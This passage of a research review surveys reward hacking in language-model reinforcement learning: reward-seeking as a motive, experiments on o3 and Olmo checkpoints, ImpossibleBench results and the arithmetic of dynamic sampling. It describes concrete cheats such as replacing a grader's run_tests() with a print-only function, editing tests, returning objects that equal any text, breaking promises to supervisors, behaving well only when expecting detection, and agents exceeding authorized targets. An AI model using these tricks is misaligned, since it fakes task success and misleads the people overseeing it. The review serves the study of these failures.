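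The main limit on using the Price equation to warn of hacking is that it needs the model both before and after an update, so it explains only changes that have already happened. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tries to predict early changes from the starting model alone. Its formula resembles one geneticists use to predict how a population responds to selection, where the response depends on how strongly selection favors a trait and how readily the trait can vary. The paper tests the formula on answer length in three settings, including one where a different prompt and token budget reversed the usual trend toward longer answers. Nobody has yet used the formula to predict hacking.

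### A trick and a concern with the grader

A model might use one trick on many tasks, or it might learn to work out what the grader will accept on every task, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this motive from reward hacking, which is a behavior. A model can show either one without the other, both, or neither.

| | Reasons about what earns reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
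|---|---|---|
| Hacks | Sees that it could hard-code the tests and concludes that this would score higher | A simple game-playing agent steers a boat in circles to collect points |
| Doesn't hack | Sees that it could hard-code the tests, expects a grader to catch it, and refrains | Solves the task as intended |

The companion post to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives a coding example of hacking without reward-seeking. A model could learn to mark difficult tests as skipped whenever they appear, without thinking about why this is rewarded.

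A model that has only learned to replace `run_tests()` needs a different repair from one that reasons about the grader. If a developer moves the tests to a separate process, replacing `run_tests()` stops earning reward, and further training should suppress it. A model that reasons about the grader can look for another exploit. It can also behave well while it expects to be caught, in which case its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved.

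Meinke sees the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example. Training surely hadn't rewarded breaking into that company, so on this view the agents worked out the attack from a general pursuit of a high score. That is plausible, but a strong habit of searching for stored answers, of the kind Gui observed, might also lead an agent to such an attack without any thought of reward.

Reward-seeking also comes in degrees. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one contributor doubts that o3 would seize control of its reward signal if it could, and suggests that the model aims to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts. The contributor still expects reinforcement learning to push capable models at least partly toward pursuing whatever training selects for.

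### Why varied training could favor thinking about the grader

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should emerge. A model could in principle memorize a good action for every training environment without ever representing reward, so reward-seeking isn't inevitable.

In the toy model, every rollout either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. Each kind has its own success rate in each environment, which can rise to 100% with practice. The more often the model produces one kind of rollout, the faster that kind's success rate rises. The outcome depends on three quantities.

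The skill gap is how much more often a rollout succeeds when it includes reasoning about reward. Learnability is how quickly each kind of skill improves. Transfer is how much practice in one environment carries over to another, and it applies separately to the skills and to the tendency to reason about reward.

In a single environment, training can favor reward-seeking over the direct skill in two ways. Reward-seeking may start with a higher success rate, provided the direct skill doesn't catch up too fast. Or both may start with the same success rate, and reward-seeking may improve much faster. If neither happens, the model learns the direct skill and doesn't need to think about reward.

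Training on more environments can shift the balance toward reward-seeking, because practice in one environment transfers to others. Suppose practicing reward-seeking in one environment gives every other environment 10% of the benefit, while practicing a direct skill gives only 1%. The toy model adds up these transfers, so with 101 similar environments, reward-seeking improves 11 times as fast as it would in one environment, and the direct skill improves twice as fast. Even if both transferred equally, more environments would favor reward-seeking if it already succeeded more often.

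The post concludes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Enough extra environments can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and this trade-off is roughly a straight line when the number of environments and the starting probability are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with environments of differing similarity and difficulty gave the same pattern, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

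Those conditions carry much of the argument, and several readers questioned parts of it in the comments:

- One reader wanted the model to include a cost for acquiring skills. A general strategy could win because it is a cheap way to perform well everywhere. But if reasoning about reward only works once the model has the direct skill, paying for both makes no sense.
- The same reader noted that a skill can be general without being a hack. Arithmetic helps in many environments too, so variety should also favor honest general skills.
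- Another doubted that reward-seeking is always easier to learn, since a drive specific to one setting may make the best strategy there more obvious.
- A third argued that the post merges two questions: whether a model plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as something it can change.

The objection about general skills seems the most important for test gaming. Variety works against any narrow strategy, honest or not, but doesn't by itself favor reasoning about graders over other general strategies. The post also assumes that improving at the task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking rollouts, an assumption its author calls probably quite unrealistic. If it did help them, reward-seeking would be easier to reach.

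How far a hack spreads also depends on whether the graders vary. If a thousand different tasks share one faulty grader, a single trick works on all of them. If the tasks are instead split evenly among ten graders with different faults, a trick for one grader works on only 10% of tasks. With an honest success rate of 40%, the gap between the trick's success rate and the honest one is −0.3. Looking for the fault in each task's grader might succeed on 70% of tasks, for a gap of +0.3. Varying the graders would therefore stop the single trick but favor the search for faults.

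Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more formal version of the argument about variety. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it in several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

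This claim is more precise than the one in *Physics of RL* because it fixes the amount of compute, whereas *Physics of RL* lets training run until it converges. If a developer divides 100,000 rollouts evenly among 10 environments, each gets 10,000, but if there are 1,000 environments, each gets only 100. A skill that works in only one environment then gets a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practiced in all 100,000 rollouts.

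### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because trying to please the grader and trying to do the task produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs about what its grader would reward and checked whether its behavior changed to match.

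The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. Each set of about 4,600 documents described only what the grader rewards and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behavior to copy.

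One belief on its own isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts writing them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore taught each model two opposed preferences at once. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

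$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants it, users don't}) - \text{rate}(\text{users want it, grader doesn't})$$

where each rate is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A model that ignores both preferences scores zero, and one that always sides with the grader scores 100 points. For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds instead of percentages so that a rate already near 0% or 100% wouldn't hide a change. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law.

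To check the measure, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for the other model, a version of Kimi K2.5 that had taken up hacking less strongly.

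The jump from 33 to 86 links the two ways of spreading, because a model that had learned to cheat tests also became more responsive to a grader's preferences in programming style. But Redwood's training allowed varied hacks, which may have encouraged this change. A model that learned only to skip tests might not show it.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader during training. When the documents instead set users, leadership and EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at acting on whatever the documents taught them.

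The most striking result comes from an honesty evaluation in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise, based on about 300 samples per figure.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
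| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on what it believed would earn reward. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint did.

Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed much less. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one of those transcripts, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4.

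The strength of the study's trend varied between evaluations, and in some environments the models often failed to recall the beliefs they had been taught. The researchers also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favored the grader. And a trend over one training run doesn't show what caused it. To test the prediction about variety, researchers would need to train some copies of a model on few environments and others on many, with the same total number of rollouts, and compare their grader gaps.

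### An open model that didn't show the effect

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect didn't appear. This was a project for ARENA 9.0, a course in alignment research, and vigji released the code, the documents and every evaluation output, so others can check it.

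The two results can both be right, because the models and their training differ in ways that are important under the theories. OpenAI probably trained o3 for longer and in more varied environments, which should matter according to both *Physics of RL* and Apollo Research's framework. The o3 checkpoints may also have been trained with more graders that could be gamed. Before RLVR, Olmo 3 went through SFT and then training on preferred and rejected answers, and either stage could have made it more attentive to users from the start.

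The measurement may also work less well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues note that the documents must describe a grader that matches the model's idea of one. They expect more capable models to have clearer ideas of who grades them. A model with a vague idea might learn the facts without connecting them to its work. A course project may also be too small to detect a modest effect, such as the 16-point difference at o3's early checkpoint.

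*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that Olmo-3.1-32B-Think mentions that someone may be evaluating it roughly twice as often as Olmo-3-32B-Think does. The later model differs only in having had about three more weeks of RLVR, so the extra training did change how Olmo responds to tests. Running the belief experiment on this pair would show whether it also changed whose preferences the model follows. Greater awareness of evaluation doesn't establish that, because a model can recognize a test and still do what the user asked.

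## Hard and impossible tasks

A hack spreads faster when honest attempts rarely succeed, so the difficulty of the training tasks matters. For any given model, there are three kinds of task: those it solves in some of its rollouts, those that have a correct solution beyond its present ability, and those that are impossible because no program that follows the description can pass the tests.

The February task would become impossible if someone added a test that expects 30 days in 1900. A program that follows the full calendar rule would fail that test, and so would a program with any likely mistake. Only a program that special-cases 1900 or interferes with the grader could earn reward. If the faulty test expected 29 instead, program B, which omits the century rule, would pass by accident. Apart from such coincidences, only a hack can earn reward on an impossible task, and the same is nearly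 true of a task far beyond the model's ability.

The table shows how this affects a hack's advantage in a group of 16 that contains exactly one hack.

| Honest success rate | Chance that the hack is the only success | Average advantage of the hack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.01% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 3.5% | 1.88 |
| 5% | 46% | 3.10 |
| 1% | 86% | 3.70 |
| 0% | 100% | 3.87 |

A hack on an impossible task is reinforced about twice as strongly as a hack on a task that the model solves a fifth of the time. The impossible task has no honest solutions to reinforce, so every honest attempt in the group gets a negative advantage.

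Impossible tasks turn up in real training data by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, notes that some problems in R2E-Gym had empty descriptions. In another collection, TMax-15K, 982 tasks lacked the "oracle" programs they needed. The developers had audited their environments before training, but they did much of the checking during the run and merged 305 fixes in all. Faulty tests, like missing files, make tasks impossible, as in the MBPP+ exercise about runs of capital letters.

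### Two models that returned to hacking

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, studied what happens when models rarely earn reward honestly. They reused the LeetCode setup from *Steering RL Training*, in which a submission can replace the grader's `run_tests()` function. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard problems. Both models predate the standard use of RLVR, so they probably hadn't already learned test gaming from it.

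Training went through three phases:

1. **Failed hacks, up to about step 10.** From the first step, many rollouts included a new `run_tests()`. Most of these functions contained real checks that the model's own program couldn't pass, so the rollouts earned only 0.5.
2. **Honest attempts, from about step 10 to 25.** The models mostly stopped replacing the function and tried to solve the problems, but they seldom succeeded.
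3. **Successful hacks, from about step 25.** The models replaced the function again, this time with one that only printed a message. These rollouts earned the full 3.5, and they dominated the rest of training.

In one early example, Llama wrote a test that expected the list [1, 3, 4], but its program returned an empty list for that input. By step 100, it was answering a problem about counting swaps with a program that could return only 0 or −1, followed by a `run_tests()` function that printed "All tests passed."

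The pattern appeared in all five random seeds for both models. But "failed hacks" may be too strong a name for the first phase. Programmers often write a few tests below their code, and a model that writes a function with real checks could be doing the same, without trying to game the tests. Such a function still lowers the model's reward when its expected answers are wrong, because a correct program then fails too. That would explain why the behavior declined.

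Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, which improved their hacks. They didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that a few rollouts happened to contain a function with no real checks, and training reinforced them because they always earned full reward.

They tested whether the models returned to hacking because honest attempts rarely earned reward. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still returned to hacking.

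Then they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, trying caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start sooner in both models. This is the more informative test because the problems and the loophole stayed the same while the amount of honest practice that training could reinforce changed. Lowering the cap also raised the share of hacks among the rewarded rollouts, so the test shows the effect of honest reward relative to hacked reward.

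The models trained on medium and hard problems also lost much of their ability to solve problems honestly. The table compares them with models trained on the same problems without write access to the tests.

| | Phi, write access | Phi, no access | Llama, write access | Llama, no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate on new LeetCode problems | 99.9% | 2.5% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| LeetCode problems solved when hacking is impossible | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
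| HumanEval problems solved | 57.3% | 68.2% | 43.2% | 48.7% |

Wu and Tang also tried to prevent the hacking by measuring a shortcut signal inside the network. They built it from pairs of sentences on everyday subjects, such as one about closing a support ticket without fixing the problem and one about fixing it properly. During training, they cut the reward of any rollout that scored above its group's average on this signal. The hacking rate fell to 24.9% for Phi and 15.1% for Llama, and their LeetCode scores recovered to 12.0% and 5.1%.

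With the cut at half strength, Phi still hacked 84.0% of the time, probably because hacking still earned more than failing honestly on problems it couldn't solve. By the formula, a successful hack whose signal is one standard deviation above the group's average would keep about 0.94 of its 3.5 points, while an honest failure with a low signal earns 0.5. At full strength, the same hack would earn about −1.6.

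### When training skips the tasks a model has mastered

Honest reward can also stop teaching because it has become too reliable. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls a group silent when all its rollouts pass or all fail, since it then gives no training signal. If each of $G$ rollouts passes with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

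With 16 rollouts, a task that the model solves 95% of the time produces a silent group 44% of the time.

*DAPO* (2025) found that the number of fully solved tasks kept rising during training, which left fewer useful groups in each batch. It introduced dynamic sampling, which drops silent groups and keeps sampling tasks until the batch is full of useful ones, much as He and colleagues did in their theorem training. With this method, the model reached the same performance faster.

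Dynamic sampling can increase the share of the training signal that comes from faulty tasks. Suppose a training set has 1,000 tasks. The model always solves 800 of them and sometimes solves another 100. The remaining 100 are impossible, but the model sometimes hacks them. Dynamic sampling drops the 800 tasks that the model always solves. This leaves 100 groups that teach honest solutions and 100 that teach hacking, so the impossible tasks supply half of the training signal even though they make up only 10% of the training set.

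Ordinary GRPO has the same ratio of groups that reinforce hacking to groups that reinforce honest solutions, because groups whose samples all get the same reward provide no learning signal whether or not the algorithm drops them. Dynamic sampling puts more of both kinds in each update. Under ordinary GRPO, a batch of 100 random tasks contains about 10 groups that reinforce hacking, 10 that reinforce honest solutions and 80 that provide no signal. Dynamic sampling goes through about 500 tasks to fill the same batch, and about 50 of its 100 groups reinforce hacking.

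Under both methods, impossible tasks supply a larger share of the informative groups as the model improves. Early in training, when the model still fails some rollouts on each of the 900 sound tasks, the impossible ones supply at most 10% of the informative groups. If the model eventually masters all 900, the impossible tasks will supply every informative group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* observes that the share of dropped tasks rises with the model's skill but levels off, because results on some tasks remain mixed. In a training set with faulty tests, some of those tasks could be impossible ones that the model sometimes hacks.

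The example assumes that the model already hacks often enough for the impossible tasks to pass the filter. The next table varies the hacking rate, again with 16 rollouts per group, and counts all 100 of the sometimes-solved tasks as informative.

| Hacking rate on the impossible tasks | Impossible tasks with mixed results, out of 100 | Share of informative groups that teach hacking |
|---|---|---|
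| 0.1% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 56 | 36% |
| 20% | 97 | 49% |
| 99% | 15 | 13% |

When hacks are very rare, dynamic sampling discards most impossible tasks because every rollout on them fails. It offers little protection once hacks reach a few percent of rollouts. The share of impossible tasks kept for training falls again only after the model hacks almost every time, which is too late to prevent much hacking.

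*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard tasks, dynamic sampling greatly increases the average penalty on rejected answers but hardly changes the average reinforcement of accepted ones. An accepted answer on a hard task almost always has rejected answers in its group, so the filter would have kept that group anyway. Without the filter, rejected answers in groups with no accepted answer count as zeros in the average, and dynamic sampling removes them. The proof concerns right and wrong answers, but the arithmetic depends only on which answers the verifier accepts, so on an impossible task the larger penalty applies to honest attempts.

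### Harder logic puzzles and longer reasoning

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) compared shortcuts across tasks at different levels of difficulty. Each task describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car." A model can instead list which trains are eastbound, much as program C stored the expected answers. A verifier that checks only the labels accepts both the rule and the list.

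To distinguish them, Helff and colleagues gave the trains and cars new names and checked each answer again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but not a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the renamed one. The table gives the number of shortcuts for eight of the models, out of 250 tasks at each level of difficulty.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved with a real rule |
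|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were on medium and hard tasks. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of them, so the overall count mostly reflects that model, but GPT-5 mini shows the same trend. Some shortcuts were harder to spot than a plain list. On one task, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but only named particular cars.

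Frequent failure wasn't enough to produce shortcuts. GPT-5 mini at low effort failed 92% of the hard tasks without taking a shortcut, and GPT-4o failed 99%. With more reasoning, GPT-5 mini found more real rules and more shortcuts on the same tasks. Once its search for a rule has stalled, a model that reasons longer may have time to notice what the verifier doesn't check.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only among models they classed as trained with RLVR. Their classification of OpenAI's models is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training in detail. Two Olmo 3 models took no shortcuts even though they were trained with RLVR. Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR than Olmo 3, took 13 in 1,000 tasks. This is consistent with a training effect, but the number is small and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

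A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward from the verifier that checks only the labels, and the other from the verifier that renames the trains. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training.

For the copy trained on labels alone, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. For the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. The copies differed only in their verifier, so the reward caused the shortcuts. The experiment had only one run of each kind and didn't vary the difficulty, so it doesn't show that harder tasks would have widened the gap.

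### Tasks made impossible on purpose

If a developer knows that a task has no honest solution, every pass is suspect. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used this idea in *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often finished models cheat. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter existing tasks' tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected output with a wrong one, such as 30 days for February 1900. A conflicting change keeps the right test and adds a copy that contradicts it, so that February 1900 must have both 28 and 30 days.

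The benchmark has 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. Zhong and colleagues removed any SWE-bench task whose altered tests accepted either the official fix or an empty patch. They couldn't run this check on the LiveCodeBench problems because they had no official solutions for them.

The models could see the tests and submit up to 10 times. In the main experiments, the prompt included instructions to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a one-off change and 54% of those with a conflicting change. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%. The rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

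On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one case, GPT-5 wrote code that returned an object that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory expected values. Other programs counted how many times a test had called them and gave a different answer the second time.

These rates measure how finished models behave, not how training changed them. They also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with looser prompts and 1% of the time with the strictest one. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which is impossible on these problems. Some of those passes may therefore reflect a choice between conflicting instructions more than a wish to deceive.

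Letting models stop and ask for human help also reduced test gaming. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's test-gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

The frontier models of late 2026 don't seem to have public ImpossibleBench scores, but their developers have run similar tests. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives results on the company's own impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of the time, and 37.5% with the prompt.

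After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a security challenge that has no permitted solution. The developers' tests differ from ImpossibleBench and from one another, so their percentages can't be combined with the 2025 results to show a trend.

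### Training on or toward impossible tasks

Two groups have used ImpossibleBench to study the effects of training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on hackable coding environments from Yudelson and Ivanov's project and tested it on ImpossibleBench before and after. The model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench problems, but only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks.

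Copies of the model trained to follow a written set of principles, which included never gaming an evaluation, still learned to hack the coding tasks. Adding a reward for following the principles during training on these tasks didn't reduce the hacking.

That experiment used impossible tasks only for evaluation, but Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used them for training. They built 103 LiveCodeBench problems with incorrect tests, in the style of ImpossibleBench, and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on them for 24 steps of GRPO. The prompt included hints about two hacks that would work: ending the program before the tests run and hard-coding the expected outputs.

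In runs where the model learned to hack, its hacking rate reached about 100% by the end. But in some runs it never learned, even though only hacking could earn reward and the prompt described what would earn it. After training on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model learned faster and more reliably, and in nearly every run it was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Both results fit the account of first exploits, because ruling out honest solutions doesn't by itself lead the model to its first hack.

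### When the hack is hard too

Harder tasks do not always produce more hacking. Within Impossible-SWEbench, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that even a model that cheats may need to understand a large codebase before it can make the altered tests pass.

This is consistent with the results on scarce reward. Every task in ImpossibleBench has an honest success rate of zero, so the original difficulty can't change how scarce honest reward is, but it can change how hard the hack is. In ordinary training, both vary at once. The equation for a shared tendency to hack depends on the hack's success rate minus the honest one. The table uses invented numbers to compare a hack that needs some understanding of the task, such as special-casing a complicated test,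 with one that always works, such as replacing the grader.

| Task | Honest success | Special-casing succeeds | Gap | Replacing the grader succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Medium | 30% | 70% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Very hard | 2% | 10% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.98 |

The push toward special-casing is strongest on tasks of medium difficulty, while the push toward hacks that ignore the task keeps growing as tasks get harder. One such hack is the print-only `run_tests()` in Wu and Tang's experiment. Another is copying a fix that the environment leaks. Gui found that models searched for leaked fixes after honest attempts had stalled.

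This distinction might also explain why the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on Countdown hard-coded answers less often on LeetCode than on HumanEval, which is easier. But comparisons between whole benchmarks are less reliable, because benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench, even though SWE-bench has more complex tasks, but they also gave the models tools and editable test files on SWE-bench. In further experiments on the same tasks, adding tools made most models cheat more often.

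### What filtering gives up

Leaving out the tasks that a model can't solve may reduce test gaming. Phi-4-mini did not game the tests on Wu and Tang's easier problems, and dynamic sampling already drops a task whenever all its rollouts fail. But a developer who filters by difficulty will next remove the tasks that the model can barely do, which are the ones that teach it new abilities.

Suppose a developer samples 16 rollouts per task and discards every task with no success. A task that the model solves honestly 1% of the time has an 85% chance of being discarded. With 256 rollouts the chance falls to about 8%, but sampling takes 16 times the compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the same problem with dynamic sampling, arguing that it confines training to a narrow range of medium-difficulty tasks and may limit progress on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

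*Reinforce-Ada* instead spends more rollouts on harder tasks so that rare successes are more likely to appear, but this also makes rare hacks more likely to appear. A hack with a probability of 0.1% per rollout appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts and 23% of groups of 256. More sampling on hard tasks is worthwhile only when the tests are sound enough that most successes are real.

A model may also learn less from passing a hard task than the pass suggests. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined the reasoning behind correct answers. That reasoning was worse on problems that the model had seldom solved at the start, and it stayed poor on problems where training failed to improve performance. Dropping the problems that don't improve would lose less useful training than their occasional successes suggest, but a developer can't be sure in advance which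 hard problems they are.

Filtering by pass rate also can't distinguish hacks from real solutions, because it uses the proxy reward. An impossible task that the model hacks in 20% of rollouts has the same pass rate as a sound task that it solves in 20%, so a rule that keeps tasks of medium difficulty would keep both. The rule would exclude impossible tasks only until the model learned to hack them, and they are harmless before then.

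Developers can do better by separating impossible tasks from difficult ones, since a model can't learn an honest skill from an impossible task. When a reference solution exists, they can run it against the tests and set aside any task on which it fails. This would catch the February test that requires 30 days, but not tests that accept the reference solution and reject other valid ones, which the audit of SWE-Gym found on many tasks. Someone has to examine the rollouts to find those. The *Avalon-M1* developers did this throughout training, and Anthropic describes a renewed effort to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior.

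A developer could also reward the model for reporting that a task is impossible, which would give it an honest way to earn reward on such tasks. Too large a reward would encourage false reports. If every report earned 0.2, a model that solves a sound task 10% of the time would earn more on average by reporting it as broken than by trying to solve it. A working hack would still earn 1, so the reward for reporting wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to cheat.

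Rewarding only correct reports avoids the first problem. The developer could mix in tasks with deliberately altered tests, as in ImpossibleBench, and reward a report only on those tasks. The model would then have to learn to tell a broken task from a hard one, which is a useful skill in itself. ImpossibleBench also let models ask for human help, and its results suggest that some models would use such an option. However, it offered the option only to finished models and didn't train with it.

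## Why a hack can cost less than a solution

Replacing a check function takes one line, while an honest solution to a hard problem can take pages of reasoning. An ordinary outcome reward doesn't depend on the amount of work, so a 100-token hack and a 1,000-token solution that pass the same tests both earn 1, and in the same group they get the same advantage. Needing less work can still help a hack if it makes the hack succeed more often, if the developer rewards brevity, or if the training algorithm treats short rollouts differently.

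### Fewer steps that can go wrong

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the result. An attempt with $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 95% reliability per step, a 40-step solution succeeds about 13% of the time and a 3-step hack about 86%.

| Reliability per step | 40-step solution | 3-step hack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 73% | 71 points |
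| 95% | 13% | 86% | 73 points |
| 99% | 67% | 97% | 30 points |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99.7% | 4 points |

In the equation for a shared tendency to hack, the rate of spread depends on this gap, so a hack would spread about 20 times as fast at 95% reliability per step as at 99.9%. Real errors are less final than the calculation assumes, because a model can test its own work. If it fixes four out of five mistakes, its reliability rises from 95% to 99%. But developers also give better models longer tasks, and a model with 99.9% reliability again completes a 2,000-step task only 14% of the time.

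In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, measured reward hacking rises with the size of the reference solution, which fits this pattern. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, this is a correlation among already trained agents, and large programs also have more parts that a test suite can miss.

A training experiment comes closer to testing the idea. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. One version stated the answer outright. The others required one to three short calculation steps to recover it, so 12 might appear as 3×3+3. When the answer was stated outright, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each added calculation step delayed this, although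 every version ended near full reward.

Making the hack harder therefore slowed it but didn't stop it. A longer calculation takes more tokens, leaves more room for error and may be harder to recognize as a hint, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied hacks that save the model no work, since it still has to write an answer. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as the judge and added a bonus for a planted preference, such as certain words, self-praise or a special format. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each pattern, it produced the words in 100% of 300 trials, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%.

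In every run where hacking took hold except one, the pattern became at least 40% more frequent over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format hack, which was the hardest pattern for the model to produce. This suggests that how reliably the model can produce a hack matters even when brevity can't, but the evidence is one slow run that used a judge instead of tests. Reliability also didn't determine when hacking began. On the same dataset, the format hack began at step 301, while self-praise, which was easier to produce, began only at step 478, probably because it tended to accompany bad answers early in training.

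*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a condition for when honest work can compete with a hack that carries no risk. A model must judge whether a Python function is correct. It can submit a counterexample, which a checker has to confirm, or answer "correct", which earns reward on every faulty function that the tests miss. If the model finds a valid counterexample with probability $p$, a confirmed one pays $r$ and the bluff pays $b$, honesty should survive when

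$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

With equal rewards, honesty can't meet this condition, because $p$ never exceeds 1. If a model finds a valid counterexample a quarter of the time, the reward for finding one must be more than four times the reward for bluffing. The version for GRPO adds a correction and gives more weight to functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. Neither version accounts for answer length. Training also raises $p$, which creates the "race", and the model can end up honest if it learns to find counterexamples before bluffing takes over.

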